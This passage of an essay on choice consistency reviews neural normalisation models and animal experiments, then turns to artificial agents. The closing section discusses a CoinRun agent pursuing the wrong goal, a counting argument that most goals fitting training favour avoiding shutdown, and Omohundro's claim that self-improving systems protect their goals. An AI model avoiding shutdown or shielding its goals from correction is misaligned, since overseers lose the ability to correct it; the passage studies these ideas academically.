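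firing rate for option i = vᵢ^α / (M + sum of wⱼvⱼ^α over all the options)

Here v is an option's value, M reflects the values the agent has recently come to expect, w is the weight given to each option, and α controls how steeply the response rises.

For example, suppose α and all the weights are 1, M is 10, and the rates are multiplied by 100. When the only options are A, worth 20, and B, worth 18, the denominator is 48, so their rates are 41.7 and 37.5. Adding C, worth 12, raises the denominator to 60 and lowers the rates to 33.3 and 30, which shrinks the gap between A and B from 4.2 to 3.3. If the noise in the rates has a size of 2, the agent takes A 89 per cent of the time without C and 84 per cent of the time with it, even though it almost never takes C.

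B's share therefore rises from 11 to 16 per cent when C joins the menu, which violates regularity. Independent noise cannot raise B's share, because a new option gives B one more rival to beat. Normalisation makes choices follow the ranking less reliably, but A is still chosen more often than B, and choices between pairs still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity in this example. Glimcher acknowledges that the basic model cannot explain clear reversals of preference, and that these would need a version with more stages or one that handles attributes separately.

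Glimcher argues for normalisation on the grounds that a neuron can fire only so fast. Without it, several valuable options would all produce firing rates close to the maximum, and the agent would struggle to tell the options apart. Normalisation scales the rates down to a range where their differences are detectable. The brain can also represent the values it encounters most often with the most precision, which makes errors more common among unusual values.

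Changing the expectation M is another way to test the idea. In one experiment that Glimcher describes, hungry people stated how much they would pay for 30 snacks. They then spent 300 trials bidding only on the ten snacks they valued most or the ten they valued least. When all 30 snacks returned, people who had been bidding on the best ones offered less than before, and those who had been bidding on the worst offered more, by about 10 per cent at first. The menus they had recently seen had changed their state, and the shift faded as they continued to bid.

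Evidence for the third-option effect is less settled. Neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys respond roughly as the model predicts, but experiments on people have given mixed results. One study found no effect, but a reanalysis of its data suggested that most participants showed a weak one. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* extends the explanation to roundworms. Even if normalisation occurs, it may not be as efficient as possible, and Glimcher describes how closely the brain approaches the optimum as an open question.

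### A cyclic rule that reduces errors

Normalisation reduces the precision needed to compare options but makes some choices inconsistent. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) claim, more surprisingly, that a rule that produces cycles can be more accurate than one that does not. Their rule, selective integration, compares options one piece of information at a time and gives less weight to whichever option scores lower on that piece.

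The rule helps when much of the noise arises late, after the agent has combined the information, because it can widen the gap between the options before that noise is added. Suppose that A scores 8, 6 and 4 on three attributes and B scores 5, 7 and 3, so their totals are 18 and 15, a gap of 3. If the agent halves the lower score on each attribute, A has 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 and B has 2.5 + 7 + 1.5 = 11, a gap of 4. With late noise of size 2, the chance of choosing A rises from 82 to 88 per cent.

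The same rule produces a cycle among the three boxes of ornaments. When the buyer compares X and Y, X is ahead on the red and green balls and keeps its full total of 3. Y's total falls to 2.5, so the buyer takes X. The buyer also takes Y over Z and Z over X. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the threshold rule's, because selective integration favours the box that is ahead on more colours, while a threshold favours the box with one large advantage. An experimenter could use the direction of the cycle to tell the two rules apart.

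Tsetsos and colleagues support their claim with three experiments and report that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration. This would be expected if the rule compensates for noise, but a correlation across individuals does not prove that the rule evolved for this purpose.

The benefit also depends on the options. If A scores 10, 4 and 4 and B scores 5 on everything, their true totals are again 18 and 15, but halving the lower score on each attribute reduces the gap to 1.5, and the chance of choosing A falls from 82 to 68 per cent. Selective integration is therefore worth using only if options with one outstanding attribute and several slightly weaker ones are uncommon, or if the agent can relax the rule when it meets them. Its cycles among the ornaments do not reduce accuracy, because the three boxes have equal totals and no choice between them is a mistake.

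## Experiments on animals

Biologists have reported inconsistent choices in bees, birds, worms and a slime mould. Random error, thresholds and attribute-by-attribute comparison can all produce such choices. Whether these reports count against consistent preferences depends on how close the options were in value, whether hunger and training stayed the same, and whether chance could explain the results.

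### Reported breaches

In 1994 Sharoni Shafir reported intransitive preferences in honeybees. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, describes the result as mixed, because most of the bees satisfied weak stochastic transitivity but some did not. A few exceptions could also come from noise, if the options were close and each bee made a limited number of choices.

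Grey jays, which hoard food for the winter, violated strong stochastic transitivity when collecting food to store. Their choices also violated the weaker forms of stochastic transitivity.

In 1999, Hurly and Oseen reported a different kind of inconsistency in wild rufous hummingbirds. The birds preferred the flower with the steadier nectar supply when offered two, but the one whose supply was intermediate in steadiness when offered three. This reverses the ranking of two options, which violates independence, though not necessarily regularity.

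Latty and Beekman's slime mould, whose food choices depended on irrelevant alternatives, is the most surprising case because it has no nervous system. Economists have explained some human inconsistencies by regret or overconfidence. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that if an organism unlikely to have such feelings shows the same pattern, researchers should look for an explanation that applies to both humans and that organism.

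### Decoys and hunger

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that decoys change animals' choices by changing how much the animals eat. To test this, they trained starlings to peck coloured keys for food. Two of the options were meals that the birds should find about equally attractive, and the other two were decoys.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including a 60-second pause |
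|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick meal | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The amount of food per second of delay usually predicts starlings' preferences well. By that measure, the two meals are equal and each decoy is half as good as either meal. But a one-minute pause followed every feeding, and over the whole cycle the slow decoy supplies four times as much food as the small one. A bird trained with the slow decoy is therefore better fed than one trained with the small decoy when it chooses between the two meals.

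In the first condition, ten starlings chose between the large and the quick meal without decoys, and received extra food that matched what one decoy or the other would have given them. They preferred the large meal more strongly when the extra food was scarce (p < 0.008), so hunger alone could shift their choices.

In the second condition, six birds trained with the decoys and the experimenters did not control their intake. When these birds chose between the two meals, they again tended to prefer the large meal more after training with the small decoy, though the effect was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.06). In the third condition, another six birds trained with the decoys but received enough extra food to equalise their intake. The choice of training decoy then had no detectable effect on their preference (p = 0.68).

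The experimenters also tested the effect of adding a decoy option. Within a single course of training, the decoy made no significant difference in either group. Inconsistent choices appeared only in the group with uncontrolled intake, and only when the experimenters compared two-option choices from one course of training with three-option choices from the other. In that comparison, the quick meal's share of choices was higher with three options than with two, which violates regularity (p = 0.049), and the ratio between the two meals' shares also changed (p = 0.039).

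The groups were small, and a test on six birds could easily miss a moderate effect. The experimenters tested each group separately, and a p-value of 0.06 in one and 0.68 in the other does not prove that the two groups differed.

Other results support the hunger explanation. The difference in preference grew during a session as the difference in intake built up, but only in the group whose intake was uncontrolled. The direction of the effect also counts against the usual theory that a decoy adds to the appeal of an option that is clearly better than it. The large meal is as big as the slow decoy and comes sooner, while the quick meal comes sooner but is smaller. The slow decoy should therefore have made the large meal more appealing, but the birds preferred the large meal more after training with the small decoy.

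Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain this by supposing that food benefits an animal less as its reserves grow. For example, let the benefit be the square root of a bird's total reserves. If a bird has 4 units, the large meal takes it to 9 and the quick meal to 6, a difference in benefit of 0.55. If it has 20 units, the totals are 25 and 22, and the difference is 0.31. A hungry bird loses more by taking the quick meal, so it should choose that meal less often.

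Hunger can shift choices in either direction, which weakens this kind of explanation. Some other experiments found that hungrier animals were more impatient, so a critic could use hunger to explain a shift either way after the fact. Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the condition without decoys to predict the direction of the effect in the other conditions.

### Jays and hummingbirds reconsidered

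Schuck-Paim and colleagues then applied the idea to two published experiments. In one, Waite first gave grey jays 25 choices between two tubes. Some jays chose between one raisin and three, each half a metre inside a tube, while others chose between two tubes with one raisin each. All the jays then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside. Going deeper probably seemed more dangerous to the jays. Those that had previously been offered only one raisin per tube chose the three raisins more often.

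Those from the richer background had already collected about 62 raisins each, compared with 25 for the others. With smaller hoards, the second group had more to gain from another three raisins. They may have valued the options just as consistently as the first group while needing food more.

The other experiment, by Bateson, Healy and Hurly, gave rufous hummingbirds three kinds of flower.

| Flower | Nectar | Sugar concentration | Relative rate of energy gain |
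|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 µl | 40% | 81.9 |
| Competitor | 45 µl | 30% | 92.0 |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | 59.5 |

The birds' preference for the competitor over the target grew stronger when the decoy was present. If the birds made a fifth of their visits to the decoy and split the rest evenly between the target and the competitor, their energy gain would fall by about 6 per cent. Hungrier birds might then favour the competitor because it yields energy fastest. The usual theory of decoys again predicts the opposite, a shift towards the target, because the target beats the decoy on both volume and concentration, while the competitor beats it only on volume.

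These reinterpretations are plausible, but neither experiment measured the birds' hunger in a way that would confirm them. They also don't cover the jays' cycle or the hummingbirds' 1999 reversal, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that an animal's state explains every reported inconsistency. Differences in hunger could also produce a cycle if an animal is offered each pair of options in a separate block, because the pairs may leave it with different amounts of food. The jays may also have expected food they left behind to remain available, as in the Bristol models.

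### A cycle in roundworms

The roundworm *C. elegans* finds food by smell. It has only 302 neurons, so researchers can look for the cause of an inconsistency in its choices as well as the pattern. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with two attractive substances at the edges. A chemical paralysed the worms when they arrived, and after an hour the researchers counted how many had gone to each substance.

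Researchers tested worms on every pair of 28 options, which were different doses of seven substances and a neutral liquid. In more than 85 per cent of cases, the worms preferred the option that attracted more of them when paired with the neutral liquid. But their preferences among three odours formed a cycle. They preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

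Iwanir and colleagues had adjusted the doses to make the cycle as robust as possible, so their result doesn't show how common cycles are. But they repeated the three comparisons on 14 days, and each preference was statistically clear, so random choice between near-equal odours cannot explain the cycle.

Different tastes among the worms cannot explain the cycle either, although a group can produce a cycle when none of its members has one, as in Condorcet's paradox. Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority of worms that had chosen thiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, which suggests that they had no settled taste for thiazole and that nearly every worm preferred diacetyl to thiazole. A worm with that preference cannot also prefer thiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl if its preferences are transitive. Different worms would have to hold those two preferences,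 so a majority could not hold each of them, yet a majority did.

The retest does not rule out that each worm's ranking changes from moment to moment, but experiments on the worms' neurons suggest a more specific explanation. When the researchers filled the air of the dish with a moderate amount of diacetyl, thiazole repelled the worms instead of attracting them. Thiazole in the air did not reverse their attraction to diacetyl.

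An example with invented numbers shows why this imbalance matters. Suppose that thiazole attracts a worm with a strength of 6, isoamyl alcohol with 5 and diacetyl with 4, and that the smell of diacetyl reduces the attraction of thiazole by 3. The worm chooses thiazole over isoamyl alcohol by 6 to 5, isoamyl alcohol over diacetyl by 5 to 4, and diacetyl over thiazole by 4 to 3. If thiazole also reduced the attraction of diacetyl by 3, the worm would choose thiazole over diacetyl by 3 to 1, and there would be no cycle.

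Iwanir and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both odours. Using a protein that glows when neurons are active, they found that AWA responded less to thiazole when diacetyl was present. Mutant worms with defective AWA neurons avoided thiazole even without diacetyl in the air. Mutants lacking only the receptor with which AWA detects diacetyl were attracted to thiazole as usual, and stayed attracted when diacetyl was present.

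The researchers therefore propose that AWA normally draws the worm towards thiazole while other neurons weakly repel it, and that diacetyl weakens the attraction until the repulsion is stronger. The mutants are good evidence that this receptor causes the switch, but the explanation of how the neurons combine to produce the cycle is still a model.

The same imbalance also produced clear violations of the conditions on larger menus. With a neutral liquid as the third option, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When thiazole replaced the liquid, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10 per cent chose thiazole. Adding thiazole to the pair also raised diacetyl's share to more than half, which violates regularity.

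This experiment avoids most of the problems with the bird studies. The worms were genetically identical, grew up in the same conditions and went without food for the same 45 to 60 minutes. Their attraction to the odours is innate, so they did not have to learn about the odours by eating.

Thiazole mixed with diacetyl smells different from thiazole alone, so a defender of consistency could count it as a different option. But smells matter to a worm because they signal food, and a food source is no worse because another one is nearby. The worm's sense of smell is therefore an unreliable way to compare the two. It is unclear whether this would harm a worm in the wild, since the dish contained no food and the odours may have been stronger than in nature.

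Cycles were rare even in worms. The 28 options make 3,276 possible triples, but Iwanir and colleagues could classify only 351 of them with confidence after allowing for variation between days. Of these, 243 involved three different substances, and about seven of those (3 per cent) were cycles.

### Starlings and mice that chose consistently

Starlings have passed several tests of consistency. In one pair of experiments, some birds learned five options that differed only in the delay before food, and others learned six that differed only in the probability of food. Both groups showed strong stochastic transitivity, and neither violated independence.

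Starlings have also chosen fairly consistently between risky options. In *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings*, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2002) offered the birds food sources whose delays varied by different amounts. The birds strongly preferred more variable delays, and their choices satisfied both regularity and strong stochastic transitivity. Bateson (2002) varied the number of pellets instead and also found no overall breach of transitivity or regularity. But how strongly the birds preferred their favourite to their second choice changed when all three options were available. This violates only the constant-ratio rule, which can be reasonable to break, as Debreu's example of the music lover shows.

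*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) describes a larger test with 15 mice that lived in a cage with four water dispensers. In one part of the experiment the dispensers gave different amounts of water (22, 19, 14 or 6 microlitres), and in the other they gave water with different probabilities (80, 70, 50 or 20 per cent). Some pairs, such as 22 and 19 microlitres, were close enough to make mistakes likely.

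The mice satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in every set of options, and their choices were also consistent with strong stochastic transitivity. In seven of eight comparisons, they chose the better option more often when the gap between the two options was widest than when it was next widest, and the exception was small enough to be due to chance. Adding a worse option did not significantly change their relative preference between the best two in any of eight further comparisons, and none of the mice violated regularity.

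The experiment controlled for many of the usual problems. The mice could drink whenever they liked for 18 hours a day and made nearly 600 choices in that time. The researchers discarded the first 250 to allow for learning, swapped the positions of the best two dispensers on alternate nights and tested the combinations in random order. The random order mattered because the mice were still improving. When the researchers repeated one comparison of volumes at the end, the mice chose the better dispenser more often than before. If every mouse had met the pairs in the same order, this improvement might have looked like an inconsistency.

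Rivalan and colleagues conclude that consistency is the norm when experimenters properly control an animal's state and information. Their evidence supports this for options that differ in one attribute. Cycles like those of Tversky's employer require a second attribute to decide the close cases, so these mice had no chance to show them. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, earlier breaches of consistency had appeared only when options differed in more than one attribute.

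### Hunger and random error in marmosets

Yamada tested how hunger affects the consistency of choices in six marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. Each monkey chose twice between every possible pair of five foods (banana, apple, sweet potato, white bread and steamed cake) in each of three conditions. In the sated condition, it had eaten an hour earlier. In the second, it was due for its midday meal, and in the hungry condition, it had missed its morning meal.

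On average, 15.8 per cent of triples were cyclic when the monkeys were sated and 15.4 per cent before the midday meal, but 5.4 per cent when they were hungry (p = 0.039). Random choices would give 25 per cent. Yamada found no significant change in how often each monkey chose each food, so the monkeys seem to have kept roughly the same ranking and followed it more reliably when hungry.

The logistic model predicts this if hunger makes the differences in value between foods larger relative to the noise in the monkeys' choices. Schuck-Paim and colleagues' hungry starlings also chose the richer meal more reliably. But Yamada acknowledges that choices between pairs cannot distinguish less noise from larger differences in value. He also suggests that well-fed monkeys may have been sampling different foods to check how good they were.

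The monkeys made only two choices per pair of foods, which is very few, and Yamada counted every combination of individual choices as a triple, giving eight triples for any three foods. If a monkey takes bread over potato twice and potato over apple twice, but chooses once each way between bread and apple, the single choice of apple over bread makes four of the eight triples cyclic. On average, sated monkeys had about eight more cyclic triples out of 80 than hungry ones, and two such choices could account for that difference. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that hunger reduces random error, but it can't show that any of the monkeys had cyclic preferences.

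### Measuring how common cycles are

Pfefferle and colleagues propose that researchers who rank options from pairwise choices should also report an intransitivity ratio, which measures how common cyclic triples are. People's choices between pictures were less consistent when the pictures were closer in appeal, so a ratio means little without some idea of how far apart the options are in appeal. The marmosets' 15.8 per cent and the worms' 3 per cent are not directly comparable, because Yamada counted individual choices while Iwanir and colleagues counted only triples they could classify with confidence.

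The ratio also depends on how large a majority counts as a preference. In one experiment, Pfefferle and colleagues offered six rhesus macaques two bottles at a time from a set of five liquids, and measured how much each monkey drank from each bottle in 15 minutes. They compared a threshold of 50 per cent, at which almost any difference counts as a preference, with one of 65 per cent, at which anything between a 35 to 65 split and a 65 to 35 split is a tie.

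The higher threshold removes many accidental cycles. In the logistic model, an agent choosing between two options whose values differ by half a unit of noise picks the better one 62 per cent of the time, so an accurate measurement would count the pair as a tie. But the higher threshold would hide a real cycle in which the animal chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. Researchers can avoid choosing between these errors by reporting the ratio at several thresholds, along with the number of choices behind each preference.

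Pfefferle and colleagues also warn that a group's ranking may not represent its members, and propose a second measure, the consensus error, of how well individual choices agree with that ranking. An even split between two options may reflect the apparatus more than the animals' preferences. The paper describes mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze with one drink at each end, these mice went left and right equally often and rarely drank anything. Their turns alone would have led an observer to conclude that they were indifferent.

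### Values learned in different company

An animal can also misjudge an option because of the other options available when it learned about that one. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, trained starlings with four symbols, shown one at a time, that each led to two pellets after a fixed delay. In one setting, the delay was 5 seconds for symbol A and 10 seconds for B. In the other, it was 10 seconds for C and 20 seconds for D.

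When the birds later had to choose between B and C, which both had a 10-second delay, the seven that completed the experiment chose C 69.7 per cent of the time on average (p = 0.002). C had been the better option in its setting, and B the worse option in its own.

Hunger is unlikely to explain the preference for C, because the researchers adjusted the pauses so that birds received food at the same rate in both settings. The birds hadn't misremembered the delays either, since their pattern of pecking over time was similar for B and C when the researchers occasionally withheld the food. The two options had the same delay and amount of food, so the birds lost nothing by preferring C.

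The birds also preferred A to C, so their choices form no cycle and fit the ranking A, C, B, even though the real values of B and C are equal. An observer who described the options only by their delays could still find an inconsistency. Suppose a bird preferred a symbol with an 11-second delay, learned alongside a 20-second one, to B, which has a 10-second delay. The observer would conclude that the bird preferred 11 seconds to 10, but might find the opposite preference between two symbols learned in the same setting. The bird's training would cause this inconsistency, without any change in its hunger or the menu.

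Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that starlings choose without comparing options. In the wild, starlings usually meet one item at a time and decide how quickly to go after it. If they meet two at once, each item may trigger its own response, and the bird makes the faster one. The researchers simulated this process using the birds' response times to single symbols. The simulation predicted that the birds would choose C over B 70.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they did. It was less accurate for A and C, predicting that the birds would choose C 37.9 per cent of the time when they chose it 19.8 per cent of the time.

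*Choosing fast and simply* describes another test of the idea. A response that is usually slow can win a race only when it is unusually fast, so birds should respond to an option sooner when they pick it from a pair than when they meet it alone. If they had to compare the options first, they should take longer. In the 2013 experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that comparing took extra time.

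If the response times are independent, such a race satisfies regularity, as independent noise does, but its choices may not be transitive. If the times for three options varied like the prizes in the gambles P, Q and R described earlier, the majority choices would form a cycle. The choices are transitive if the response times for different options vary in the same way around different averages.

### Information that an animal cannot use

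Starlings have also consistently chosen an option that gave them much less food. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave six starlings a choice between two options that both delivered their result after ten seconds. One gave food 20 per cent of the time, and a signal immediately showed the bird whether food was coming. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time, but its signals did not show whether food was coming. The birds could not use the information to change the result, yet they chose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time and lost 60 per cent of the food they could have had.

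The animals still chose the option with informative signals almost every time when the researchers reduced its chance of food to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent they chose it about three-quarters of the time, and at zero they switched to the other option. They also knew what the signals meant. When choosing between the signals themselves, they usually picked the one for certain food over the uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones over the one for no food.

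Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the preference would make sense in the wild, where a predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase. Suppose each chase lasts ten seconds. A predator that gives up immediately on the 80 per cent of prey that will escape averages two seconds per attempt on the informative option, or ten seconds per catch. On the uninformative option it has to finish every chase, which takes 20 seconds per catch.

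The researchers acknowledge that this calculation leaves out the time spent searching for prey. If each search takes s seconds, the informative option yields 0.2 catches in s + 2 seconds, and the other yields 0.5 catches in s + 10 seconds. The first rate is higher only if a search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. Time spent eating the prey does not change this result. The birds' preference would therefore be best for a predator that finds prey almost at once, but a mistake for one that searches longer, even if it could abandon a hopeless chase. So the researchers' explanation also requires that starlings ignore search time when choosing between options. In a second experiment, the starlings did not prefer the poorer option when the information arrived just before the result, which gives some support for the role of time.

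The starlings' choices are consistent, even though they do not maximise food. A bird that values knowing the result early, as well as eating, can rank the options this way. The experiment shows that an animal can have nearly perfect economic rationality when choosing from a given set of options while doing badly by a biological measure.

### Which breaches survive

The experiments differ in how well they controlled for the main alternative explanations.

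| Experiment | Near-equal options | State | Learning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, starlings: Schuck-Paim and colleagues | equal per second of delay, unequal over the whole cycle | intake equalised in one group | 20 sessions of training, last five analysed | six birds in each decoy group |
| Odours, worms: Iwanir and colleagues | no, clear majorities | same period without food | innate preferences | cycle repeated on 14 days |
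| Water, mice: Rivalan and colleagues | some pairs | free access for 18 hours a day | early choices discarded, order random | hundreds of choices a day |
| Foods, marmosets: Yamada | some pairs probably | hunger varied deliberately | familiar foods | two choices per pair |
| Learning context, starlings: Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2013 | identical delay and amount | food rate equalised | varied deliberately | seven birds, tested until stable |
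| Unusable information, starlings: Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015 | no, 20% against 50% | both options offered at the same moment | birds knew the signals | six birds, almost unanimous |

The worms' cycle and their violation of regularity pass all of these checks, so they are real inconsistencies in choice, although they depend on particular odours at particular doses. The starlings' apparent violations with decoys fail the checks, because they disappeared when intake was equal and never appeared within a single course of training. Random error best explains the marmosets' cycles.

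The older reports on bees, jays, hummingbirds and slime moulds remain unresolved. Hunger explains a different experiment, and mice choose consistently between amounts of water, but neither finding is a good reason to dismiss these reports. Wild animals often choose between foods that differ in several ways at once, which is when attribute-by-attribute rules can produce cycles. Repeating the jay experiment could settle much of the question if each bird began every test with the same amount of stored food, met all three pairs on the same day in random order, and made enough choices to compare its cycles in both directions. If a jay kept repeating a cycle in one direction, it would be hard to explain by either hunger or chance.

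## Theoretical arguments about consistency in artificial agents

Artificial agents are easier to test for consistency than animals because anyone with a copy of a program can restore it to exactly the state it was in before its last choice, while an experimenter can't return a jay to the hunger it felt an hour earlier. Whether we should expect artificial agents to pass such tests depends on how training affects their choices and on whether capable agents have reason to remove the inconsistencies that training leaves.

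### Training and natural selection

Most artificial agents today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers in small steps to improve a score. In reinforcement learning, the score is reward, which programmers attach to results such as winning a game. A language model first learns to predict text. Its score is a loss, which measures how far its predictions were from the words that came next. Training favours changes that raise reward or lower loss, so these scores play a role like that of fitness in evolution.

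Natural selection works on variants that arise by chance and takes generations. Training usually calculates which small changes would improve the score and makes them directly. People also choose the reward and can change it or stop training whenever they like.

Both processes correct common and expensive mistakes most strongly. Suppose that an agent chooses between two options with rewards r₁ and r₂, and takes the first with probability p, as in the logistic model. Let q be the share of training situations in which it faces this pair. If training slightly widens the gap between the agent's internal scores for the two options, average reward rises at the rate

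q × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂)

For an agent that takes each option half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the pair comes up in a tenth of situations (q = 0.1) and the rewards differ by 1, the rate is 0.025. If the rewards differ by 0.01, the rate is 0.00025, so training has a hundredth of the effect on the choice. If the pair never comes up, nothing in training corrects a mistake directly.

We should therefore expect consistency mainly in situations like those in training, and mainly between options that differ substantially in reward. Consistency can spread further because the same network weights affect many choices. An agent that learned to take berries over seeds in one maze will probably do so in a similar one. But if it learned about A and B in one setting and C and D in another, as the starlings did, it has never had to compare the value of B with that of C.

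### Reward and the agent's own goal

Training by reward does not guarantee that the agent pursues reward, just as natural selection did not produce birds that try to maximise their number of descendants. In a well-known example from the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

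An agent that always runs to the end is perfectly consistent, so a test of consistency would not detect that it fails at the objective it was trained on. Its failure is like that of the starlings that gave up food for information they could not use.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses a counting argument to show how little training may determine an agent's behaviour in new situations. Suppose that an agent reaches a new state where it can either shut down or move to one of n other states, none of which it visited in training. For any goal that favours shutdown there, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of the other states gives a new goal that fits the training equally well but favours carrying on. There are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent when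 there are nine other states.

The calculation weights every goal equally, but training may favour some goals, for example because they are simpler for a network to represent. It also assumes that the new states are entirely separate from those in training. Under these assumptions, it shows that training can fix an agent's ranking of familiar outcomes while leaving its ranking of unfamiliar ones open.

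### What an experimenter can control

When the agent is a program, an experimenter can switch off learning, save the state of the agent and its surroundings, and offer every pair of options from that same state. Unlike the mice, the agent does not get full or improve with practice between choices. Many programs also calculate a probability for each option before choosing. The experimenter can read the exact choice rates from these probabilities, whereas Yamada had to estimate choice rates from two choices per pair of foods.

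Researchers can also describe options to a language model in words, so it can choose between outcomes that it has never encountered and that nobody could arrange. Starlings, by contrast, need many sessions to learn what a coloured key delivers.

A program with no randomness makes the same choice every time its exact state is restored, so repeating the choice doesn't show how close the options were in value. To find out, the experimenter has to change something that should not matter, such as which option is on the left.

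A good test of a reinforcement-learning agent would use several items with known rewards, placed in pairs at equal distances from the agent. Some pairs would be common in training and others absent. If the formula above describes training correctly, cycles should be rare among familiar items with very different rewards, and more common among items that are close in reward or that the agent has never compared. A cycle that did not fit this pattern would need another explanation, such as a rule that compares items one attribute at a time.

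### Inconsistency as waste

Some researchers expect capable agents to become consistent whatever their training. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. In a conference talk about the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards.

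Omohundro compares three ways in which such an agent might change. In a market, competitors profit from its mistakes, which gives it a reason to correct them. In evolution, rival species do the same. But these pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself could look for every weakness, including those nobody has found yet. Omohundro concludes that it would try to remove them all, as long as this did not take too many resources.

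That proviso matters when the agent values the options almost equally. If a cycle costs the agent three cents a year and finding it takes a dollar's worth of computing, a sensible agent will leave it alone. An agent that wants to remove a cycle must decide which of its three preferences to give up, and the cycle gives it no basis for deciding. Omohundro expects such systems to protect their goals from change, but the agent would have to change some of what it wants to remove the cycle.

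Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extends the argument to cases with no cycle and no trader in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible, and who can buy the following:

| Purchase | Cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant for one child | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 |
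| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 |

If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he wastes money, because he could have bought both of those instead, saved 103 lives and had $890,000 left. To avoid such waste, he must choose as though he put the same price on every life, except when an option costs more than he has left. He need not have a price in mind, but someone who knew only his purchases could work out a range for the price they imply.

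The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed rate of exchange between apples and oranges could make all three trades worthwhile.

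Yudkowsky calls what Alice did a dominated strategy, because keeping her fruit would have left her with more of something she wants and no less of anything else. Dominated strategies give a stronger reason for consistency than the money pump does, because they can occur without a trader. Every animal and program has to divide its time or energy between uses, and it can do so in a way that leaves it with less than it could have had.

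Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect consistency usually takes too much computing. He adds that people might be unable to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a machine much more intelligent than they are, and so might do best to treat it as consistent. This is reasonable for an observer who only watches the machine at work. But an experimenter who can restore the machine's state and offer it every pair of options, which the machine may be unable to do for itself, could find cycles in its preferences that it never encounters.

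He acknowledges in a note that his examples also fall short of proof, calling them "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He uses "coherence theorem" to mean a proof that an agent avoids dominated strategies only if one can describe it as having consistent beliefs or preferences.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. For any agent, we can list what it does after every possible history, meaning everything that has happened to it so far. We can then define a utility function that gives one point each time the agent acts as listed and zero otherwise. The agent always acts as listed, so it gets every available point and maximises this function.

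The forager whose choices among berries, seeds and grubs formed a cycle scores three out of three, and so does a robot that only twitches. Shah concluded that consistency alone does not show that an advanced AI will pursue goals, and that predicting this requires further facts about how people build these systems.

This is the most extreme form of the problem of the fruits labelled by day, because every option includes the agent's whole past. The Bristol models also redescribed options, as plans, but they fixed in advance what the forager was maximising. Shah's function is only a copy of the behaviour, so an observer cannot use it to predict a choice that is not already recorded. A ranking of items is much more useful, because an observer who knows the order of 28 items can predict the choices in all 378 pairs.

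AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied to Shah that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs. Someone who wants money but pays to go in circles has failed by their own standard, even though a hypothetical person who loved going in circles would have done the same thing.

The reply is right about what inconsistency means, but an observer still has to know what the agent wants, which is hard to establish without looking at its choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but argues that the pressure towards coherence affects only agents with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. The twitching robot has no such preferences, so it is under no pressure to change.

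Another reply is that training would tend to remove a preference for going in circles, even though such a preference is logically possible. Reinforcement learning usually scores an agent on what it achieves, and an agent that goes in circles achieves little. This is the kind of further fact that Shah asked for. The strength of this reply depends on whether training rewards results or the steps along the way, since an agent that earns a point for every clockwise lap will learn to go in circles.

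### The missing theorem

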